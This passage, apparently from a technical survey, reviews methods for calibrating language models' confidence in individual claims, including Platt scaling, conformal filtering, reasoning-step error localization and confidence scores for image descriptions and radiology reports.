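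Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, had three open reasoning models answer mathematics questions and state their confidence. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers, and mostly stated high confidence even when they were wrong. Training one of the models with the reward from Damani and colleagues lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

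Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence scores that a model writes. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards a score is π(u − J), where π is the probability of writing that score, u is its average reward and J is the average reward over all scores. If a model writes 0.3 once in a thousand answers, the push towards 0.3 is only 0.0005 even when its average reward is 0.5 above J. The model may therefore keep choosing among a few high scores.

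Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use a wider range of confidence scores before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for an answer is halfway between the share of correct answers and that answer's result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are correct, the target is 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. Training uses equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learns to give wrong answers low confidence without learning to copy their reasoning.

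This preparation, combined with the reward from Damani and colleagues, raised the average AUROC on mathematics from 0.824 to 0.863 and cut the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086. The experiments gave each answer a single score, so the benefit for separate claims is unknown. The DPO pairs in LoVeC and CURE may already reduce the clustering of scores, because they include low scores that the model would seldom write on its own.

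### Scores on unfamiliar subjects

Stated confidence is less reliable outside the material used for training. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics, then tested them on general knowledge and other kinds of reasoning. The ECE on these questions was 0.312 without CalibSFT and 0.182 with it, which was still about twice as high as on mathematics.

LoVeC did better when the questions resembled those it was trained on. After DPO on answers about topics chatbot users ask about, Llama's calibration error was 0.054 on similar questions, 0.061 on biographies and 0.040 on PopQA. Short trivia questions were harder, and its AUROC on them was 0.712, slightly below the 0.734 of a simple sampling method and well below the 0.859 of a model trained on 174,000 trivia questions. LoVeC was trained on about 5,600 examples, none of them trivia.

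## Calibrating the scores and choosing a threshold

Post-hoc calibration corrects a scorer's probabilities without retraining the model, by comparing the scores of labelled claims with how often those claims were right. It does not set the threshold between claims to accept and claims to delete or check.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The two most common methods start by converting a score c to log-odds:

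logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

The result is 0 for a score of 0.5, positive for higher scores and negative for lower ones. Temperature scaling divides it by a number T, and Platt scaling multiplies it by a number a and adds a number b:

Temperature scaling: p = σ(logit(c) / T)

Platt scaling: p = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

The function σ converts log-odds back to a number between 0 and 1. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 moves scores towards 0 or 1. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) points out that, for claims that are either right or wrong, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0.

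Fitting T, or a and b, means minimising the average of −[z ln p + (1 − z) ln(1 − p)] over the labelled claims, where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one. This is the logarithmic score from LoVeC's training with the sign reversed, so it too is best when the probabilities match the actual chance that each claim is correct. Testing the result requires a separate set of labelled claims.

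The hypothetical scorer Method A ranked five claims perfectly but gave them all scores below 0.1. Suppose that fitting Platt scaling to a few thousand other claims it scored gives a = 2 and b = 6.5. The claim that Renholm was born in Bergen has a score of 0.09, so its log-odds are ln(0.09/0.91) = −2.31. Platt scaling turns this into 2 × (−2.31) + 6.5 = 1.87, so the calibrated probability is σ(1.87) = 0.87.

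| Claim | Correct? | Raw score | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Bergen | yes | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Graduated in 1954 | yes | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Published her book in 1972 | yes | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Married a painter | no | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Died in Tromsø | no | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The Platt scores average 0.62, close to the 60% of claims that are correct. Temperature scaling can't achieve this, because no value of T moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other.

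As long as T and a are positive, neither method changes how the claims rank by score. The AUROC therefore stays the same, and a checker who starts with the lowest score looks up the claims in the same order.

Abbasli and colleagues applied temperature scaling and Platt scaling to GPT-4o's probabilities for whole answers to trivia questions. The AUROC stayed at 0.765 with both methods, while the ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096 with temperature scaling and to 0.232 with Platt scaling. For Mistral 7B, however, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.044 to 0.010. Fitted numbers help only if scores relate to accuracy in the new answers the same way they do in the labelled ones.

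Liu and Wu ran a much larger test on long answers, with biographies of 8,541 people. They scored each claim by how often it recurred in other biographies that the model wrote of the same person. For Llama 2 7B, the typical gap between score and accuracy was about 57 percentage points before Platt scaling and 1.5 points after it. (These figures are the square roots of the published squared errors.)

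Errors were much larger than average for some kinds of people. Liu and Wu sorted the biographies into 77 overlapping groups by attributes such as sex, and in the worst group the gap was still about 24 points after Platt scaling. Adding a separate correction for each group reduced it to about 8. These corrections can change how claims from different biographies rank against each other, but not the order of claims within one biography, because every claim about a person belongs to the same groups.

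### Why shared misconceptions defeat confidence scores

Abbasli and colleagues' claim-level method achieved a very low ECE of 0.006 for GPT-4o on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions. Its ECE was 0.412 on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.118 on the same questions.

The comparison with temperature scaling is inexact because temperature scaling was applied to the probabilities of whole answers, not to claim scores. The two claim-level results also use different signals. The TriviaQA score was how often a claim recurred in repeated answers, while the TruthfulQA score was a model's verbal rating of the claim, the default where the researchers had not tuned the mix of signals. But recurrence was also poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA for three small open models, with ECEs of 0.376 to 0.506. It was well calibrated only for the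 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with an ECE of 0.066.

The scores also ranked claims poorly. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o's claim-level scores had an AUROC of 0.370, which is worse than chance, so a checker would probably have done better picking claims at random than starting with the lowest scores. Temperature scaling had a better ECE, but with an AUROC of 0.408, it would not have helped a checker find the errors either.

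These scores fail on common misconceptions because models learn from text that repeats them. A model that has often read that people use only a tenth of their brains may repeat the claim in every sample, give it a high word probability and judge it true when asked to check. All three signals come from the same training, so their agreement adds little evidence that the claim is true. Post-hoc calibration uses only the score, so it can't separate a misconception from a true claim with the same score. Fitting it to labelled misconceptions would lower the calibrated scores of both.

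Cross-examination can help if the model's false belief is inconsistent with other things it has learned. Abbasli and colleagues tested LMvsLM, in which one model questions another about its answer over several rounds and looks for contradictions. On TruthfulQA, its ECE was 0.112 for GPT-4o and 0.066 for DeepSeek-R1. It also ranked DeepSeek-R1's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.924, but the AUROC for GPT-4o was only 0.411. For Mistral 7B the ECE was 0.997, so the method was almost completely certain and almost always wrong. LMvsLM takes about ten model calls per question, compared with about six for the claim-level method.

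If a model consistently makes the same false claim, there is no contradiction to find, and only outside evidence can expose the error. Search results and reference texts don't depend on the model's memory, although they may contain the same misconception. Abbasli and colleagues recommend adding either cross-examination or retrieved evidence when questions may rest on false premises.

These results provide little evidence about long texts. The answers contained about three to five claims on TriviaQA and four to six on TruthfulQA, while a typical biography in Bouchard and colleagues' study contained more than 20. A biography may also contain few popular misconceptions and many obscure details, and a model is more likely to vary the details than the misconceptions.

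### Confident errors in frontier models

More capable models still make errors with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) reports an audit of one leading model from each of six companies. The models answered 41 questions about invented financial and insurance documents, three times each. In one version they had only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other they had to find these among many irrelevant ones. Each model gave one confidence score from 0 to 100 for its whole answer, so the audit doesn't show how well the models would score separate claims.

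The table shows the most common confidence ranges for two of the models.

| Model | Documents | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Relevant only | 80–89 | 20 | 86.2 | 65.0% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Relevant only | 90–100 | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | All | 80–89 | 26 | 85.4 | 65.4% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | All | 90–100 | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% |
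| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | Relevant only | 90–100 | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | All | 90–100 | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% |

Fable 5's confidence scores were informative, since answers it scored in the 80s were wrong much more often than those it scored in the 90s. GPT-5.6-sol scored nearly every answer close to 98. Rescaling could lower these scores to about 82, which would match the model's average accuracy, but almost all of them would still be nearly the same.

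When the six models had all the documents, 72% of their wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. This figure is uncertain because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers in unexpected formats, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional correction to the scoring lowered it to about 50%. At either figure, a reader who trusted the stated confidence would have accepted many wrong answers.

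The models also tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.43 under the original scoring and 0.21 under the corrected scoring. A second opinion from another company's model is therefore useful, but less useful than one from an independent source.

Sánchez also describes a single incident from the writing of the paper, in which Fable 5 gave accurate tables and three false statements about the study's design in the same confident tone.

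### A threshold with a guarantee

A calibrated probability applies to a single claim, and a text made of fairly reliable claims is still likely to contain an error. If 25 claims each had an independent 90% chance of being correct, they would all be correct only 7% of the time. For 20 independent claims to all be correct 90% of the time, each would need about a 99.5% chance of being correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto set a threshold for whole answers directly, with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Their method, conformal filtering, keeps only the claims that score above the threshold and has a language model merge them into a new text. Someone first has to collect n answers to typical questions, called the calibration answers, then score every claim in them and label it true or false.

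Each calibration answer gets a number, r, the highest score among its false claims. In the Renholm biography, the false claim about the national prize has the highest score, so r = 0.87. This is the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim from that biography. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible r, because it needs no filtering.

The threshold then depends on the error allowance α, the share of filtered answers that may contain an error:

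k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

threshold = the k-th smallest value of r

With 99 calibration answers and an error allowance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 values.

To see why this works, consider a new answer whose claims nobody has labelled. It has an r too, though nobody knows its value. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its r is equally likely to take any place when all 100 values are put in order. There is then a 90 in 100 chance that it is no higher than the threshold. Whenever that happens, all the false claims in the new answer are at or below the threshold, and the filter removes them. (The argument assumes that no two values of r are equal.)

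Suppose the threshold comes out at 0.91 and the Renholm biography is the new answer. Five of its 25 claims score above the threshold: that she was born in 1931, was Norwegian, was a marine biologist, studied zoology and wrote a popular book. All five are correct, so the filter has removed all seven errors, but it has also removed 13 of the 18 correct claims.

The proof doesn't require the scores to be calibrated, or even accurate. Platt scaling would shift the scores and the threshold together, so the filter would delete the same claims. Random scores would give the same guarantee but leave very little text. The number of calibration answers matters more. An error allowance of 10% requires at least nine, and an allowance of 1% requires at least 99. With fewer, the filter must delete every claim to keep the guarantee.

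### What the guarantee leaves out

In this example, the guarantee is that all the retained claims will be correct in at least 90% of similar answers, on average. This is stronger than guaranteeing that 90% of claims are correct. Bouchard and colleagues' filter raised the share of correct claims from 0.72 to about 0.90, but it came with no guarantee about whole answers.

However, the guarantee is an average over both new answers and possible sets of calibration answers. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers from each of three datasets and split them at random 1,000 times, using half to set the threshold and half to test it. The share of fully correct answers averaged very close to the target, but because the sets were so small, it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

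The guarantee also does not give the probability that one particular answer is correct. That probability may be much higher than 90% for an easy question and much lower for a hard one. "Correct" means only that the labeller would accept the claim, so labelling mistakes carry over into the threshold.

The guarantee no longer holds if the new answers differ from the calibration answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* describes tests with models that received a reference text with each question. When the researchers set the threshold using GPT-4's outputs and applied it to answers from a small open model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration answers brought the share back to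 the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. The same researchers therefore propose reporting how many answers keep at least one claim after filtering, and how many of those are fully correct. For original answers that contained enough information to answer the question, they also measure whether the filtered version still does.

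### How much text is lost

In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, filtering raised the share of fully correct GPT-4 biographies from about 30% to 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, about three-quarters of answers were correct before filtering, and removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

Later experiments with weaker models lost more. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) filtered answers to medical questions. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) used claim-conditioned probability to filter answers on eight subjects, including biographies, cities and films.

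| Study | Model and text | Target for fully correct answers | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | GPT-4, biographies | 80% | About 50% |
| Cherian and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, medical answers | 90% | 24% |
| Cherian and colleagues, with a learned combination of four scores | GPT-3.5 Turbo, medical answers | 90% | 39% |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | Mistral 7B, eight subjects | 80% | About 16% |
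| Rubashevskii and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, eight subjects | 80% | About 17% |

For Mistral 7B, the filter deleted about 82% of the correct claims and left fewer than four claims per answer. The losses are so large because the method represents each answer by its highest-scoring false claim, as *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) and the other accounts all describe. One confident error can push an answer's r above the scores of most of its correct claims, and the threshold has to be at least as high as r for nearly all the calibration answers. Better ranking reduces the loss, as the third row of the table shows, but shared misconceptions and other confident errors limit the improvement.

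Another way to keep more text is to weaken the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto proved a version that requires only a chosen share of the retained claims to be correct, but found that it helped little. For biographies, Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer because their scores were too weak to give a useful guarantee of no false claims.

### Thresholds for different subjects and questions

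A single threshold can be too strict for some subjects and too lenient for others. When Rubashevskii and colleagues aimed for 80% of filtered answers to be fully correct, the result for Mistral 7B was 86% on inventions but only 73% on landmarks. For Gemma 3 12B the range was wider, from 65% on artworks to 88% on films.

Setting a separate threshold for each subject gives each one its own guarantee, but it requires knowing the subject of every question and having labelled answers for every subject. Rubashevskii and colleagues also developed a method that works without subject labels. A small neural network predicts from the wording of the question how strict the threshold should be, and the method divides each claim's uncertainty score by that prediction. It then sets one threshold for the adjusted scores in the usual way, using labelled answers. Because these answers were not used to train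 the network, the overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly.

The table shows how far the share of fully correct answers was from 80%, averaged over the eight subjects.

| Method | Needs subject labels | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | No | 3.60 points | 6.45 points |
| Threshold adjusted to the question | No | 0.87 points | 0.85 points |
| Separate threshold for each subject | Yes | 0.33 points | 0.50 points |
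| Cherian and colleagues' method | Yes | 1.63 points | 2.12 points |

The adjusted threshold deleted about as much text as the single one. It deleted more on subjects such as landmarks, where the single threshold had been too lenient, and less on subjects such as inventions. Its results also varied more across random splits of the data.

Cherian and colleagues' method can handle overlapping groups, such as medical topics and question sources. For biographies, they grouped people by Wikipedia page views. The method met its target for both famous and obscure people by keeping more claims about the famous and fewer about the obscure. None of these methods can guarantee 90% for every individual question. Cherian and colleagues explain that earlier mathematical work showed this to be impossible without strong assumptions, unless the method removes so much that the result is useless.

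They also propose setting a minimum share of claims to keep and letting the probability that the filtered answer is fully correct vary. For each medical question, their method estimates the probability it can guarantee while keeping at least 70% of the claims, then reports that probability with the filtered answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo explained how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee would have removed nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The reported probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the actual share of fully correct answers well.

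This is more honest than presenting every answer as equally safe. But like any whole-answer score, the 63% doesn't show which claim to look up, the age limit or the number of doses.

### Deleting doubtful claims or flagging them

A tool can use the same threshold to flag claims instead of deleting them. With a threshold of 0.91, it would flag 20 of the 25 claims in the Renholm biography. A checker who looked up all 20 would have 18 correct claims and seven corrected errors, whereas the filter would leave only five claims. The same guarantee would apply to the unflagged claims, which would contain no errors in at least 90% of similar biographies, on average.

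But 20 flags are little help to someone with time for five checks. A threshold of 0.5 would give only five flags, with no guarantee that the unflagged text was sound. Conformal thresholds suit a reader who wants to know which claims they can reasonably skip. A reader with time for only a few checks gets more from the order of the scores, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Deletion makes more sense when nobody will check the text, for example when one program passes it to another. Unlike flagging, it hides doubtful claims from people who could check them. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed the date and place of birth and a statement about award nominations from GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. A reader of the filtered version would have no birth date to look up and wouldn't know that the model had given one. Filtering also treats each claim as independent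 of the others. In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) consider this acceptable for biographies but not for linked steps of reasoning.

Flags keep the information but leave the checker to verify it, and the checker may still trust errors that weren't flagged. Putting the calibrated probability beside each claim, instead of only a flag, would at least show that Renholm's prize and her death in Tromsø are less certain than her nationality.

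## Confidence for reasoning steps and for objects in images

Most claims in the Renholm biography are independent of each other, so an error about her birthplace doesn't affect whether the claim about how many children she had is correct. In a derivation, each step uses the results of earlier ones, so a single error can invalidate every step after it.

Suppose someone asks a model what the fuel for a research trip will cost. The ship sails 120 km to a station at 20 km/h and returns by the same route at 30 km/h. It burns 50 litres an hour, and a litre costs 2 euros. The correct answer is 1,000 euros, but the model makes a mistake in step 2.

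| Step | Follows from the question and earlier steps? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The outward trip takes 6 hours | yes | yes |
| 2. The return trip takes 5 hours | no (120/30 = 4) | no |
| 3. The ship is at sea for 11 hours | yes | no |
| 4. It burns 550 litres | yes | no |
| 5. The fuel costs 1,100 euros | yes | no |

### Wrong steps and steps that rest on them

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake like step 2 a native error. Steps 3 to 5 are accumulation errors, which are valid by themselves but rest on a wrong premise. The checker should see step 2 first, because correcting it shows how to correct the rest. Someone who started with step 5 would confirm that 550 × 2 is 1,100 and might trust the answer more.

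The PARC method has a language model list the earlier steps that each step directly uses. The model then checks each step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against only those earlier steps. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks every valid step that depends on a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of steps that two models classified correctly in school mathematics solutions with wrong final answers.

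| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier text | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, all earlier text | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8 | 88.8 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| Native error | 60.9 | 75.3 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Accumulation error | 12.0 | 57.5 | 13.2 | 44.9 |

Narrowing the context helped most with accumulation errors, though Llama also rejected more correct steps. Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, produced the labels, and the researchers found problems with 5 of the 71 error labels they checked.

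PARC sorts steps into categories. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, give each step a score instead. Their method, ARES, goes through the steps in order many times. In each run, it estimates the probability that the claims kept so far entail the next step, then keeps that step with the same probability. A step's score is its average over N runs:

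τ_k = (1/N) Σ e(C_i, s_k)

Here C_i is the set of earlier claims kept in run i, and e is the probability that they entail step s_k.

Suppose step 2 has an entailment probability of 0.2, so it survives in a fifth of the runs. Step 3 gets 0.95 in those runs and 0.05 in the others, for an average of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. This average correctly marks the 11 hours as doubtful but doesn't show that the fault lies in step 2. The 0.95 shows that, because it means step 3 is fine if step 2 is. A display would need both numbers for the checker to know which step to look at.

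On long synthetic chains, ARES had an F1 of 90.3%, 27.6 points higher than the next-best method. It had little or no advantage on PRMBench, a standard set of reasoning errors. With GPT-4o mini, it scored 0.640 on PRMBench, while asking the model to judge the whole chain scored 0.643. The statistical guarantee in the paper's title covers only the precision of the average. For five steps, after 265 runs, there is a 95% probability that every score is within 0.1 of its long-run value, but the entailment model can still be wrong.

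### Keeping a claim only with its support

Ordinary conformal filtering judges each claim separately, so it can delete a reasoning step but keep later steps that depend on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, coherent factuality, which requires every claim in an answer to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge.

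Their filter starts with a graph, which GPT-4o draws, showing which claims depend on which others. It removes the claims that score below a threshold, then any remaining claim that depends on a removed one. Suppose the question about the ship also asks for the cost of food, which adds two correct claims.

| Claim | Rests on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outward trip, 6 hours | – | 0.90 |
| 2. Return trip, 5 hours ✗ | – | 0.40 |
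| 3. Total, 11 hours ✗ | 1, 2 | 0.70 |
| 4. Fuel, 550 litres ✗ | 3 | 0.80 |
| 5. Fuel cost, 1,100 euros ✗ | 4 | 0.60 |
| 6. Eight people eat three meals each, 24 meals | – | 0.65 |
| 7. Food cost, 120 euros | 6 | 0.85 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary filter deletes only claim 2 and leaves three false claims. The graph filter also deletes claims 3, 4 and 5, because each depends directly or indirectly on claim 2. It keeps claims 1, 6 and 7, which are all correct.

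Calibration works as before, except that an answer's r is now the lowest threshold at which the claims kept by the graph filter are coherently factual. For this answer, r is 0.40. Without the graph, it would be 0.80, the score of the false claim about 550 litres, and only claims 1 and 7 would be kept. The reader would see a food bill without the number of meals it is based on.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues scored claims by how often they recurred in five other answers. In one version, they averaged each claim's score with the median score of the claims that depend on it. This would raise claim 6 from 0.65 to 0.75, but it would also raise claim 2, which is wrong, from 0.40 to 0.55, because the later steps that repeat its error have higher scores. Even so, this version kept the most text at strict targets.

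Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested the filter on GPT-4's answers to competition mathematics problems, 28% of which contained errors. With a target of 90% coherently factual answers, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims, and with a target of 85% it kept nearly 90%. Human annotators judged the filtered answers. The ordinary filter missed these targets because it did not ensure that the claims supporting a kept claim were also kept. However, only 64% of the error-free answers at the 90% target still included a correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter.

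A bad graph doesn't break the guarantee if people label the filtered answers directly, but it can cause the filter to remove correct text. All ten of the GPT-4o graphs examined were good enough, compared with four of ten from Llama 3.1 70B. However, GPT-4o struggled with long answers, and the graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained cycles. Mo and colleagues apply the same standard to science questions, replacing faulty steps while the model is still writing.

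A tool for checkers could keep every claim, flag claim 2, and use the graph to mark claims 3 to 5 as depending on it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues left human studies for future work, but found that GPT-4o and Llama graded the coherent answers more accurately than the ordinary filtered ones.

### Locating the first error

Many confidence methods give a whole chain of reasoning only one score. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) criticizes semantic entropy and other sampling methods for this, and argues that the practical goal is to find the first step that goes wrong.

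Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, sample 20 solutions to a problem and keep those with the correct final answer. A reasoning step gets a high confidence score if similar steps appear in the correct solutions. This requires the correct answer, which a checker usually doesn't have. A second version, GIBS, avoids this problem by training a small network on 2,000 solutions to predict which steps belong to the pattern shared by correct solutions.

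Across three models and three sets of questions, GIBS had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.81. Scores from word probabilities, or from asking the model whether a step was correct, never had AUROCs above 0.61. To check that GIBS wasn't just detecting errors that followed from an earlier mistake, Liu and colleagues repeated one test with only the first wrong step of each solution. The AUROCs were 0.62, 0.68 and 0.79 for the three models, so GIBS locates first errors with moderate success.

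Most of these labels came from GPT-4o, but people also examined 50 wrong solutions from each of two models. The step they identified as the error had the lowest score in 30 of one model's solutions and 40 of the other's. That would help someone who already knew a solution was wrong. The test included no correct solutions, where flagging the lowest-scoring step would be a false alarm.

Probes on a model's internal activations did worse at finding the decisive step. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and 8B. They cut each wrong solution off at many points and had the model continue from each one up to 16 times. The decisive step is the first one after which no more than 10% of continuations reach the correct answer, whether they start there or at any later point.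 It may not be the first mistake, because reasoning models sometimes correct their own errors.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The probe was least useful for solutions that a single step had ruined, which is where a checker would most need it. For the 8B model, it gave 81% of these solutions at least a 50% chance of being correct, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued.

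No single probe located the decisive step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the solution, though an average of five probes beat the rule in one of two training set-ups. Subhnil and colleagues point out that whether a step is decisive depends partly on what the model writes afterwards, which isn't available to a probe that uses only the text so far. Their correctness probe is therefore evidence that internal signals can predict a wrong answer, but not that they can show a checker where the solution went wrong.

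Developers also use step scores without a checker. *ReProbe* (2025) uses a probe to choose among possible next steps, and *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025) uses average token confidence to decide which model should write the next step. In tests on dialogue and tool use, *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) found that step scores exposed faulty reasoning behind correct answers.

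### Objects and attributes in image descriptions

When a model describes a picture, a checker can compare each claim with the picture itself. Claims can be wrong about which objects are present, their attributes (such as colour), their number, or how they are related. In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) split descriptions into claims and compared several ways of scoring them.

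One score is the probability of the claim's words given the image. This can be high for an object that is merely likely, such as a bowl of fruit in a kitchen. Another score therefore measures how much the image changes the probability:

c(s) = ln [P(s | prompt, image) / P(s | prompt)]

Suppose the claim about the fruit has a probability of 0.30 with the image and 0.25 without it. Its score is ln 1.2 = 0.18, so the model would have been almost as likely to make the claim without the image. If "a cat is asleep in the sink" has a probability of 0.02 with the image and 0.0001 without it, its score is ln 200 = 5.3, even though this claim is less probable than the one about the fruit. The third kind of score comes from a separate model, such as CLIP, that measures how well a text matches an image.

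Li and colleagues used these scores to conformally filter descriptions of 500 photographs. GPT-4o supplied the labels. Before filtering, 87.8% of the descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, contained an error. With CLIP scores and an error allowance of 10%, the filter removed 95.3% of the wrong claims.

That result looks much less useful for human checking. The published F1 of 0.504 implies that only about a third of the claims the filter removed were wrong, roughly the same share as if it had removed claims at random. For GPT-4o mini, which made fewer errors, the share was about 5%, again no better than random. The filter caught most errors by removing most of the text, so flagging claims at the same threshold would hardly narrow a checker's search.

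Li and colleagues could keep more claims about chest X-rays and scanned invoices, with the same guarantee, when they scored the claims with small specialised models instead of the large models' own probabilities. They used BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, for the X-rays and a model trained on document layouts for the invoices.

### Findings in radiology reports

Radiology is the most developed case, because an X-ray report is a list of findings that a specialist has to approve. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. Their method, ConRad, uses the same kind of logarithmic reward as LoVeC. The training applies only to the confidence scores, so the model can't increase its reward by deliberately writing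 errors.

An automatic grader labelled a sentence correct if the radiologist's original report supported its finding. Training lowered the ECE from 0.438 to 0.239 and raised the AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633. The published counts for 6,317 sentences show what flagging at different thresholds would achieve.

| Flag sentences scoring below | Sentences flagged | Unsupported sentences caught | Unsupported share of unflagged sentences |
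|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27% | 33% | 53% |
| 8 | 67% | 75% | 44% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 36% |

Flagging a random 27% of sentences would catch 27% of the unsupported ones, so the scores add little. Even among the 53 sentences with the highest score, more than a third had no support in the original report, so a radiologist could not safely skip any of them.

The labels may exaggerate the problem, since a true finding counts as unsupported if the first radiologist didn't mention it. Original reports contain mistakes too. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed each report and found wrong sentences in 11.0% of the original reports and 12.3% of those written by the AI system MAIRA-X.

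Errors this rare also make flagging harder because false alarms can outnumber useful flags. Suppose 100 reports contain 800 sentences, 14 of them wrong, and a scorer flags 60% of the wrong sentences and 10% of the correct ones. The radiologist would get about 8 useful flags and 79 false alarms.

Other methods compare each finding with the image instead of relying on the confidence of the model that wrote the report. *RadRef* (2026) has a vision model answer two opposite questions, whether a finding is present and whether the chest is free of it:

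I = ½ (p + 1 − a)

Here p and a are the probabilities of "yes" to the first and second question. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, the belief that the finding is present is 0.8. If both are 0.9, the belief is 0.5, which means complete uncertainty, so a model's general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't count as evidence. RadRef then compares these beliefs with what the report asserts or denies. It works without a reference report, but its purpose is to grade reports.

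In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to detect wrong findings and locations. Its results had a concordance of 0.997 with checks against the ground truth, where 1 is perfect agreement. They created artificial errors for training by altering correct reports. In mathematics, Mukherjee and colleagues found artificial errors easier to detect than real ones, so the method needs testing on the mistakes that current report-generating models make.

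Some medical tools give confidence scores that are too coarse or too uniform to help a person decide what to check. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that gives one confidence score per answer. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), language models checked whether a report's conclusion matched its findings and gave most of their verdicts a confidence of 5 out of 5.

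### Labellers, raters and checkers

People took part in several of these studies, mainly to provide labels. Annotators judged filtered derivations and located errors in wrong solutions to evaluate the methods, and nobody compared their work with and without the scores. One experiment has shown people confidence for the components of a model's reasoning while they checked it.

In the clinical test of ConRad, Bani-Harouni and colleagues also compared confidence with labels. Three raters scored every sentence in 50 reports, and the model's confidence in each report as a whole predicted whether most raters would accept every sentence, with an AUROC of 0.61. The test didn't cover the model's confidence in individual sentences, or whether seeing any confidence score would change a radiologist's review.

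Trials that measured radiologists' work tested AI-drafted reports, not confidence in individual findings. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists who edited AI drafts wrote better reports in less time than colleagues who worked alone. Readers in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) also saved time and praised how the model worded uncertainty, but the study didn't isolate the effect of that wording.

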